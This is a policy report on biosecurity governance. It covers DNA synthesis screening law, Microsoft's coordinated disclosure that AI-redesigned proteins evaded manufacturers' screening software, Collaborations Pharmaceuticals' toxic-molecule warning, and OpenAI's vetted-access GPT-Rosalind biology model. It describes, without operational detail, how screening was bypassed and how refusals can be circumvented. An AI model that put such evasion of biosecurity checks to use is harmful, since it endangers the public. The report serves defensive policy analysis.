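The signatories asked Congress to make screening and record keeping mandatory for companies that sell synthetic DNA or make the machines that produce it. Records would let investigators trace orders that had passed the first check, including any that looked suspicious only alongside others. The signatories called the evidence on present AI risks "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. They wanted Congress to act that session and suggested that states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

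Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed in Fortune that the AI executives wanted protection from a threat their own technology had helped create. The law they requested would bind a different industry. It would not affect which models OpenAI or Anthropic could release, and it would cost them very little. The manufacturers, by contrast, were asking Congress to regulate their own business, although those that already screened had less to pay and more to gain from the law.

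### Screening law in late 2026

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had no general screening requirement in force when IFP published its strategy in June 2026. The United States moved furthest toward one in the following months.

| Jurisdiction | Existing rules | Plans for wider rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A November 2026 policy for buyers with federal life sciences funding, fully in force from October 2027 | Two bills in Congress |
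| United Kingdom | Voluntary screening guidance, alongside criminal law on dangerous pathogens | The government has named mandatory screening a priority |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty to screen | Mandatory screening in the proposed Biotech Act |

President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The new policy requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

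The new policy includes checks that the voluntary system lacked. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards, verify the screening tools and test suppliers instead of relying on suppliers' own claims. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

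The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that sells to both covered and uncovered customers may screen everyone, since running two systems could be awkward. One that sells only to uncovered customers has little reason to change. A later administration could rewrite the policy, and NIST can carry out its duties only if it has funding.

A law would be harder to undo and could cover all manufacturers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require manufacturers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A bill on the same subject reached the House on 31 August and went to the Energy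 and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November NTI was urging the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, though the letter's signatories had hoped for one sooner.

In Britain, companies and buyers can follow the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The guidance also sets out existing law, including a 2001 anti-terrorism act that controls listed pathogens and some DNA derived from them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimated that mandatory screening would bring Britain £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. In February 2026, the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that his department had invited the centre to present that study (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). The department has also surveyed manufacturers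 with RAND Europe, so officials were still gathering evidence on a policy the government had already named as a priority.

RAND Europe estimated that voluntary screening guidance would bring the European Union average net benefits of €193 million a year, compared with €1.1 billion from making screening a condition of EU research funding and €4.6 billion from a mandatory rule like the one in the proposed Biotech Act. The European Parliament and the Council must adopt the act before it can take effect.

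A gift from Sentinel Bio helped pay for the study. The amounts depend on guesses about how often rare disasters happen and how much damage they do. The ranking of the options is more believable than the amounts, because a rule that reaches more manufacturers leaves an attacker fewer alternatives. The new US policy most resembles the middle option. If RAND Europe's estimates applied to the United States, which they may not, that policy would provide roughly a quarter of the benefit of a universal rule.

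### Small firms, benchtop machines and foreign suppliers

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because small competitors struggle to afford compliance. According to Hovde and colleagues, about four companies control much of the bulk DNA market: Integrated DNA Technologies, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. A screening mandate could help them keep that position. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, among the main policy challenges.

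Hovde and colleagues are largely unpersuaded by this concern. They argue that the large companies' real advantage is cheap mass production. Dozens of smaller companies instead make long or difficult sequences, at prices high enough that screening is a small part of the total cost. Start-ups often work closely with each customer and already know what the DNA is for, so regulators could accept simple documentation of that. Many also have to screen anyway because they sell to federally funded scientists.

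This reply is convincing about software, which a small company can get free, but less so about staff. A company with ten employees may have nobody qualified to judge a flagged sequence. Shared services could help. IFP proposes a credential that a scientist would earn once and use with every manufacturer, instead of being checked separately by each one. Hovde and colleagues suggest pre-approving researchers whose institutions have already registered to work with dangerous pathogens, much as airports pre-approve some travelers. Neither arrangement yet operates across the industry, so a mandate introduced before then would be hardest on the smallest companies.

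Benchtop synthesisers raise a different objection because they print DNA inside a laboratory, so a buyer does not have to send each sequence to a manufacturer. The US health department's voluntary guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, already recommends that makers of these machines check customers and build in sequence screening. The November policy requires machines bought with federal life sciences funding to run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

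IFP reports that modern cryptography can support screening on these machines even without an internet connection. Few laboratories own one today, so adding such controls now would be much easier for makers than altering thousands of machines later. Yet Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in November, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, that as far as they could tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines. Even if the technical approach is sound, someone still has to build it and persuade makers to use it.

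Screening standards are harder to extend to foreign suppliers. China has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA, more than any other country. Some belong to the consortium, but by January 2026 only one Chinese company had attested that it followed the US framework. Scientists told Hovde and colleagues that American laboratories were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China. Strict US rules could speed up that shift if they did not apply to imports.

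Supporters of a mandate would apply the same rules to any company that sells to American customers. Hovde and colleagues put the US share of the world market at 55%, so many foreign manufacturers would have to comply or lose important business. Hopkins also expects screening to spread without a treaty because manufacturers want access to the US market. RAND Europe adds that laboratories have little reason to move abroad to avoid the checks, since DNA is a small part of most research budgets. It also says the major manufacturers already face similar expectations in several countries.

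That pressure works only on companies that want American or European customers. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) points out that many manufacturers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue. A manufacturer that sells only at home could ignore American rules. Supporters reply that a mandate can be useful without reaching every company, because an attacker who has to search for a supplier may give up or attract attention.

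Screening also has to keep up with technology. Microsoft researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some screening software, and Monrad and colleagues now think screening gene-length orders is not enough on its own because of new laboratory techniques. They also warn that more capable AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated. Sentinel Bio is paying for improvements and remains optimistic about them, but it has begun a second programme on other checkpoints, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens. Its staff accept that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped, and say they would give it lower priority if that happened.

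## Microsoft's protein study: publishing a weakness and restricting the data

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, found that the screening software DNA manufacturers rely on missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They had to decide whom to warn, how long to stay silent and how much of their evidence to share with other scientists, rather than whether to launch a model.

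### Whom Microsoft told, and when

Horvitz was helping to organise the October 2023 summit at the University of Washington that led to the protein designers' pledge, and he wanted a concrete case to present to the participants. David Baker, whose institute hosted the summit, also worked on the case, according to The Tech (2025).

The researchers first approached the chief executives and chief scientists of two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Both companies' software missed the redesigned proteins. Horvitz then shared a paper privately with a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity staff at the White House science office. He recalled on Microsoft's research podcast that an official from that office called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

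Horvitz also asked the head of Microsoft's security business how his teams handle such flaws. Horvitz adopted their usual procedure, which is to tell the people who can fix the flaw and say nothing in public until the fix is in use. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN, which makes screening software, helped decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within hours already knew so much that excluding them would achieve little.

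| Date | What the group did | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Confirmed the flaw with two manufacturers | The companies, some officials and a few summit participants |
| Within about two weeks | Made the first repairs | Makers of the main screening tools as well |
| July 2024 | Sent details of the flaw and the updated software to manufacturers | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium |
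| December 2024 | Posted a preprint with many details left out | Everyone |
| 2 October 2025 | Published in *Science*, with more details and a way to apply for the rest | Everyone |

Microsoft's accounts of the timing differ. Wittmann said all the major screening platforms had a repair within a week or two, while Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work. The two accounts probably refer to different stages. The first repair dealt with a single toxin, and the group then tested 72 proteins (62 controlled toxins and ten viral proteins) to see whether the repair worked more widely. Microsoft also says the project was confidential for two years, but the preprint made the flaw public after about 14 months.

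The repairs greatly improved detection in computer tests. Before them, some tools flagged hardly any of the sequences that most worried the researchers. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that after the repairs, an average of 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still got past four commonly used tools. But the researchers never made the proteins, so they do not know how many of the flagged or missed sequences would have produced harmful ones.

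The July 2024 notice went out through the consortium, but not every manufacturer is a member. Manufacturers that do not screen their orders had no screening software to fix.

### Arguments over what to publish

Wittmann said the group spent a year and a half to two years deciding what the paper should contain, far longer than it spent on the repairs. Officials, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave contradictory advice. Some said nobody should ever share such information because a single misuse could be catastrophic, while others said nobody could build defences without it. Peer reviewers at *Science* later asked for some of the sensitive details the group had withheld.

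In the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist described an earlier round of review. Each reviewer's opinion depended on how much risk they would tolerate. The most cautious had the most influence, because the writers tended to remove material until everyone was satisfied. Diggans wanted shared definitions of dangerous information so that reviewers wouldn't have to argue from their own instincts.

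Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the same workshop that his company's outside experts had agreed fairly easily about its models. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. If so, a developer can influence the advice it receives by what it asks. A narrow question makes agreement easier, but the experts may then miss a danger that takes longer to appear.

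Withholding data also made the warning less convincing. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), said that people who had signed the protein designers' pledge welcomed the study because it contained measurements. Many earlier papers on AI and biosecurity had included little data to support their warnings.

The group eventually judged each item by how much it would help someone who already had the publicly available tools. This let them restore to the *Science* paper a lot of the information they had left out of the preprint. For the rest, they needed an option between publication and secrecy, which US policy on fundamental research had not provided. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, such research was either openly published or classified. Journal editors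 who received worrying virus studies almost always published them in full.

### How IBBIS decides who gets the data

IBBIS, a non-profit foundation based in Switzerland, holds the withheld material and judges requests for it. Alexanian described three tiers of material. The least sensitive contains the redesigned protein sequences. The next also shows whether the screening software caught each sequence, and the most sensitive contains the researchers' code.

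Applicants must give their identity, their affiliation and their plans for the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The process draws on the checks DNA manufacturers make on customers. Alexanian said most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should be approved, and that someone without an institution can explain why. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree. Google DeepMind, by contrast, decides at its sole discretion who receives the weights of AlphaFold 3.

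Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. After that, IBBIS has to rely on the agreement. Carter and Butchello favour managed access partly because it allows oversight of how people use a tool, which is difficult once someone has their own copy of a file.

Microsoft pays for the arrangement through an endowment meant to fund it permanently. Its *When AI Meets Biology* says the company copied the idea from a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, but does not give the endowment's size. An endowment outlasts the grants that academic laboratories depend on, though few laboratories could afford one.

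Under the agreement, IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft has not announced a date or test for declassification, so material could stay restricted for years simply because nobody has a strong reason to review it.

IBBIS, which Live Science describes as a neutral third party, is independent of Microsoft's business. But Alexanian helped write the study and design the access rules, so a scientist who doubts the findings has to apply to an organisation that worked on them. An expert committee and written reasons reduce that problem. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to endorse tiered access for dangerous information. Alexanian called the programme "an experiment", and its value will depend on how many people apply, how many IBBIS turns away and whether anyone manages to repeat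 the work.

### Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' warning

A much smaller company had faced a similar decision three years earlier. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses software to look for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 it was invited to an international conference on chemical and biological weapons to speak about how such software might be misused, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The conference was part of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss series that examines how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties banning those weapons (*Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*).

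Sean Ekins, the company's founder and chief executive, says in NCBiotech's *Collaborations Pharmaceuticals Featured in New Netflix Documentary, Highlights Risks of AI* that for someone running a small drug discovery company, misuse was "the last thing on my mind". He and his colleague Fabio Urbina tried their own software and found that it could also propose extremely toxic molecules.

Ekins and his colleagues published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 with two arms control specialists, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. They withheld the molecules and the details of their method, although the journal's reviewers could see the method. Ekins told Radiolab (2022) that the work took a long time to come out.

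Collaborations had less to offer than Microsoft in return for the risk of publishing, because Microsoft could point to a repair already in use. Collaborations had no equivalent group of software makers who could fix the problem before it became public, so defenders and attackers learned of the danger from its paper at the same time. The advisers who told Microsoft's group never to share such findings would have had a stronger case against this paper. Holding back the method also gave only modest protection, because the company's software was similar to open-source programs that anyone could get. The Future of Life Institute's *Sean Ekins on the Dangers of AI Drug Discovery* (January 2023) includes a discussion with him about whether scientists should disclose dangerous discoveries at all.

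The case for publishing was that other drug companies were probably as unprepared as Ekins had been, and a company cannot guard against a misuse it has never considered. A general warning was enough to make the point without the list of molecules. Microsoft's arrangement lets qualified sceptics check the results, but Collaborations set up no equivalent of the IBBIS committee, so its readers had to trust the company and the journal's reviewers.

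### How far the comparison with software security holds

Security researchers commonly warn a software company about a flaw in private and publish their findings after it has issued a patch. This approach worked for Microsoft because the people who needed to act were few and easy to find. A handful of organisations make the main screening tools, and an update to one tool can protect every manufacturer that uses it. Competing manufacturers also had experience working together through the consortium.

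A typical software flaw affects one product, so customers can switch to another while they wait for the patch. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the flaws researchers most often study in screening tools tend to appear in several tools at once. These flaws come from changes in biological knowledge and from problems in the public data that all the tools use. One discovery can therefore weaken most of the industry's defences at the same time, and every supplier has to join the response.

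Biological repairs are also hard to verify. A security tester can attack a patched program to see whether the attack still succeeds, but Diggans pointed out that nobody can make the redesigned proteins in a laboratory to test whether they work as weapons. His company started with a standard method for rating software flaws and found that it did not fully cover the risks of biological design tools.

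A fix to screening software may not last long, because the design tools keep improving. Alexanian said in 2025 that "the clock is ticking" on the changes her group had made. Diggans wanted someone to repeat the study every six months, since the tools used in it were already two years old.

Repeating it will require an organisation that can receive warnings and coordinate repairs. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which IBBIS hosts, has begun to do this. Its members have dealt with at least one other possible flaw, from a study led by Ben-Gurion University. They have drawn up data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice, and are setting up a permanent working group to connect the people who find flaws with those who maintain the tools.

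The consortium's funding is much less secure than that of the IBBIS archive. Its 2026 appeal, *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium*, reported that it had enough money to last until the end of the year and asked for between $162,500 and $539,800 to continue through 2027. Microsoft's endowment pays for storing and sharing data on a flaw that the industry has largely repaired, but not for finding or repairing new ones.

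### What Microsoft had at stake

Microsoft gave up very little revenue by restricting the material, since it does not sell synthetic DNA and the withheld sequences and code had no obvious customers. It did spend staff time on the project, fund the endowment and wait a long time to publish. Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies took a larger commercial risk by letting outsiders test their screening, because their customers and regulators would eventually learn that it had failed. The secrecy protected them because the public learned of the flaw and the repair at the same time.

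Microsoft did have something to gain. Wittmann said that offering a solution helps to avoid "a knee-jerk reaction" that would stop people using protein design tools for beneficial purposes. He also argued that safeguards should focus more on the whole system of biological research than on individual models, because the models are dual-use. That argument is technically sound, and it also suits a company that develops AI models for biology. The project repaired the screening software and placed no limits on the design tools.

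Microsoft has since cited the study in calling for stricter DNA screening requirements, backed by compliance checks and enforcement, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*. The requirements would fall mainly on DNA manufacturers, many of which also want them.

Collaborations also withheld something it could not sell, because a drug company has no market for poisons. Neither case shows what a company would do if the dangerous item were its main product. IBBIS loses no income when it turns an applicant away, but a company that sells access to a biology model loses a customer. Such a company could still copy the outside committee, the written reasons for refusal and the money set aside in advance, but it would have to let outsiders reject some of its customers.

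## OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind: a biology model for vetted organisations

OpenAI sells access to GPT-Rosalind, a language model with extra training in biology, and OpenAI staff decide which customers may use it. Microsoft, which had no product to sell, gave that kind of decision to an outside body. GPT-Rosalind answers some advanced biology questions that OpenAI's ordinary models refuse, so the company relies mainly on vetting customers to prevent misuse.

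### The High and Critical thresholds in biology

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models might help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, expected "some of the successors of our o3", a reasoning model, to reach the company's high-risk level, according to the Miami Herald, which cited Fortune. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in biology, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, and OpenAI switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution.

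In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical capability as High if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and the help must go beyond what that person could get from the tools available in 2021.

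A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if it could complete the whole engineering process without a human when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must then halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

OpenAI fixed the comparison at 2021, which avoided the moving baseline that weakened Google DeepMind's assessment of AlphaFold 3. However, another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

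The definition of High is still vague. AI Lab Watch, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is unclear whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them to qualify. OpenAI could therefore classify a model either way, and in 2025 it chose the more cautious classification.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a capability threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way past the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards. If a model is rated High, the committee also receives a report on how someone could misuse it, which safeguards would prevent that, and how well they work. The committee can recommend release,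 ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. Consulting outside experts is optional. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a model is safe from malicious users. Staff can show that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch an abuser in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it. For GPT-Rosalind, it relies mostly on the third argument.

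These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after another model, Astra, came close to the Critical threshold in computer security.

### From American companies to laboratories abroad

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for what it called qualified Enterprise customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the organisations OpenAI was working with. The model reads scientific papers, analyses data, proposes hypotheses and plans experiments.

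The first version of GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a set of tests of research skills. It did better in a trial with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten attempts to predict what the sequences would do ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

OpenAI also released a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. These include AlphaFold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, and anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's standard models. The usual refusals and filters on those models still apply. OpenAI therefore restricted its new biology model but not the software that helps a general model operate biology tools. Google DeepMind and the Frontier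 Model Forum have both described combining general models with biology tools as a risk.

Access widened quickly over the next six months.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access, if OpenAI approved them |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Enterprise customers in the United States |
| 29 May | Developers of biodefence tools worldwide, at OpenAI's expense, and selected US government and allied partners |
| June | Eligible organisations worldwide, including those without an Enterprise account |
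| 11 September | No new group, but the research preview ended and OpenAI announced prices from 5 October |
| 15 October | Academic laboratories, free for a limited period |

The May expansion included a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. One of its first members, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, makes software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does, which could help manufacturers recognise designs unlike any known pathogen. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which was working on vaccines during an Ebola outbreak. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and for studying emerging threats. A filter might block work on emerging threats, so vetted access lets defenders do work that an ordinary subscription may not allow.

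OpenAI set the terms on which governments could join. Just over a week earlier, President Trump had postponed an executive order that would have set up a government review of the most powerful models before release, R&D World reported.

In June, OpenAI extended access to organisations worldwide. In *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026), it named the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk as a customer and offered organisations without an Enterprise account a workspace managed by OpenAI.

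University laboratories did not get their own scheme until October, which OpenAI announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Laboratories that pass the vetting can have up to 30 free ChatGPT Business seats for up to 12 months, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). Small laboratories must still show that they are run well enough to pass.

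### Vetting in place of refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026) gives the fullest account of the safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is the company's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences. OpenAI trained it "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries" and calls trusted access the primary safeguard.

The model should still refuse a malicious request that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But a capable attacker would hide a malicious purpose, so this refusal training will mostly stop people who are careless or open about their intentions.

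Unlike OpenAI's widely available models, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also has no real-time blocking of unsafe answers. Automated classifiers only help staff find suspicious activity to review, so a customer could receive a harmful answer before anyone had reviewed it, and would still have it even if OpenAI later closed the account.

An organisation that wants the model must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good governance and safety oversight, and keep access secure. On the application form, *Request access*, OpenAI asks for evidence of a system for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for safety. The person who applies must also pass a government identity check. OpenAI verifies that a non-government applicant is a real business and screens it for compliance problems. Selected government bodies have a separate route for approved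 work such as outbreak preparedness.

Approved customers are then responsible for much of the access control. They must limit the model to staff who need it, give each person no more access than the job requires, and remove people who no longer have a reason to use it. OpenAI vets the organisation but lets it choose the individual users, so a large drug company could give access to hundreds of scientists whom OpenAI has never checked.

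OpenAI monitors for signs of weapons work, hacking, unauthorised access, and use that does not match the customer's approved purpose. It combines the classifiers' findings with information about the account and, where available, a specialist's review. How closely OpenAI can monitor use depends partly on how the customer has set up the model. If something seems wrong, OpenAI can ask questions, restrict the customer's access or end it.

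The Safety Advisory Group approved this plan and found that it sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Outsiders have little evidence with which to judge that finding. The system card's ten tables of test scores cover only what the model can do, not how well the vetting or monitoring works. OpenAI does not report how many applicants it rejected, whether anyone applied under a false identity, or how long a reviewer takes to notice a suspicious request. Those figures would be more useful than another biology score because vetting is the model's main safeguard.

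### How GPT-Rosalind-5.5 compares with GPT-5.5

OpenAI tested the model for usefulness and danger. The danger tests also included GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to produce an answer.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench: research tasks from working scientists | 63.4% | 58.8% | Not given | Not given |
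| Labwork Bench: predicting how changes affect an experiment | 63.2% | 55.8% | Not given | Not given |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% | Not given |
| Troubleshooting published procedures | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | Not given |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% | Not given |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% | Not given |
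| Picking the protein that binds | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA better than a free program does | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |

The largest gain was on unpublished procedures. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changed details of any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. Every question described a mistake and the failed result. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved about 14 more of the 156 questions than GPT-5.5. This matters for safety because beginners usually lack this kind of practical knowledge, although answering a written question is very different from running a successful experiment.

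Most of the other differences are small. On published procedures, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored lower by the equivalent of one question in 108. It also did slightly worse in virology, the subject most relevant to biological threats. OpenAI explains that it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating such threats. This is a weaker safeguard than excluding data from training, as was done for Evo 2, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 keeps whatever virology GPT-5.5 had learned.

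In the protein test, the model was given five very similar designed proteins, only one of which attached to its target. AlphaFold 2 had rated all five as likely to work, so the model needed knowledge beyond what that tool provides. The model had a computer, a web browser and four attempts. Someone who knew that exactly one protein worked could guess correctly 20% of the time, but the testers did not tell the models this, which may partly explain their low scores.

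OpenAI set the level of concern at 50% because biological projects have many steps and errors compound. If a project had four steps as hard as this one, it would succeed about 6% of the time with a 50% chance of success at each step, and about once in a million tries with a 3.13% chance.

The DNA test used 11 proteins that switch genes on or off. Starting from random DNA, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had to design sequences that these proteins would attach to strongly. The test compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free program. The model failed to beat Ledidi in about six out of seven cases, so anyone who wanted that ability would do better to download Ledidi. However, the test does not measure what a person could do with a model that runs specialised tools like Ledidi for them.

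These results do not show that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is much more dangerous than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also treats as High and distributes far more widely. But OpenAI's testing policy calls for versions that rarely refuse, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary user would get from them. Most GPT-5.5 users face refusals and real-time blocking, so someone with access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 can make fuller use of a similar ability.

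OpenAI therefore needs to vet organisations mainly because it relaxed its other safeguards. The company could have kept them and sold the model to everyone, but many scientists would have found it less useful. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience called the refusals on ordinary chatbots "frustrating", although he thought they were right.

Vetting works well against the risk in the High threshold, which concerns novices, because an approved laboratory has few of them. It works less well against a trained scientist in that laboratory who decides to do harm, since that person already has the skill and equipment and would also have a model that seldom refuses. The low scores on protein and DNA design are the most reassuring evidence about this second risk, because those tests come closest to work that only an expert could use, but future models may score higher.

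### A separate tier for OpenAI's ordinary models

Organisations can also apply for vetted access to OpenAI's mainline models, the general-purpose ones that the public uses. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI offers this access for legitimate biology work and directs anyone who needs its "most bio-capable models" to GPT-Rosalind.

GPT-Rosalind's permitted uses include vaccine development, data analysis, supervised teaching, regulatory work and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably covers investors examining a biotechnology company. Applicants have to show a clear public benefit, which an investor might find difficult.

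The duties are otherwise much alike. Mainline customers must also have a system for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or a break-in. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund at its sole discretion. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government customer that the law forbids to agree to this.

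This last term gives customers a financial reason to supervise their staff, which most voluntary arrangements in this field lack. It would do little in a catastrophe, because no university or start-up could pay for the damage from an epidemic. It also moves some of the legal risk from OpenAI to the laboratory that used the model.

The second tier makes OpenAI's policy more consistent. GPT-5.5 is nearly as capable as GPT-Rosalind, so the reasons for vetting only GPT-Rosalind's users would look weak. OpenAI instead asks for identification and oversight from organisations that want more help with biology from either kind of model. The policy cannot cover models that OpenAI publishes with open weights.

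### Caution and commercial interest

On 24 April, TIME wrote that it was "unclear" why OpenAI had restricted GPT-Rosalind in particular (republished by Jaano Junction as *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that trusted access lets the company "make more capable systems available sooner to verified users, while still managing risk thoughtfully". Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, similarly said in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* that the aim was to maximise use while reducing the potential for misuse.

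Both answers describe the advantages of vetting, but neither identifies a danger specific to GPT-Rosalind. The June system card partly filled that gap by disclosing that the model refuses less. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told TIME that he thought companies were restricting their best models because they were "genuinely worried". TIME found it less clear that public access to GPT-Rosalind would lead to harm, because biological research has many stages and takes longer than a cyberattack.

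Evidence also supports the commercial reading. OpenAI first offered the model only to Enterprise customers, and an Enterprise contract is not in itself evidence of good biosafety. It recruited the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain to help organisations find uses for the model. On its product page, *Rosalind*, it calls Rosalind its "life sciences brand". Anthropic was already selling a comparable product, Claude for Life Sciences, as heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* pointed out. Drug companies may also like having a model that the public cannot use. Even the free year for academics could be good business, since a laboratory that builds its work around a model may pay to keep it.

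The limits OpenAI removed as the product grew help separate the two motives. Within two months it had dropped the requirements to be in the United States and to have an Enterprise contract, both of which restricted sales. It kept its conditions on customers' purpose, governance and security. According to its help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a subscription does not automatically include access to the model. Google DeepMind did the opposite with AlphaFold 3, letting academics use the model without the virus filter but keeping the ban on commercial use. OpenAI's choices fit a company that takes vetting seriously and also wants as many approved customers as it can get.

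The limit to American customers may have had a security purpose too. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TIME that it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside US institutions. Her concern was fairness to foreign scientists, but the same difficulty makes it easier to give the wrong person access. OpenAI extended access worldwide less than two months after launch and did not explain in its announcement how it would check laboratories in countries it knew less well.

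GPT-Rosalind has had a published price since October, so OpenAI now gives up revenue whenever it rejects an applicant who would have paid. The company reviews applications itself and promises applicants a reply, but there is no mention on its form of reasons for a refusal or a way to challenge one. IBBIS offers both to people who ask for Microsoft's data. A wrongly rejected scientist may complain, but outsiders may never hear of a wrongful approval unless the approved person causes harm.

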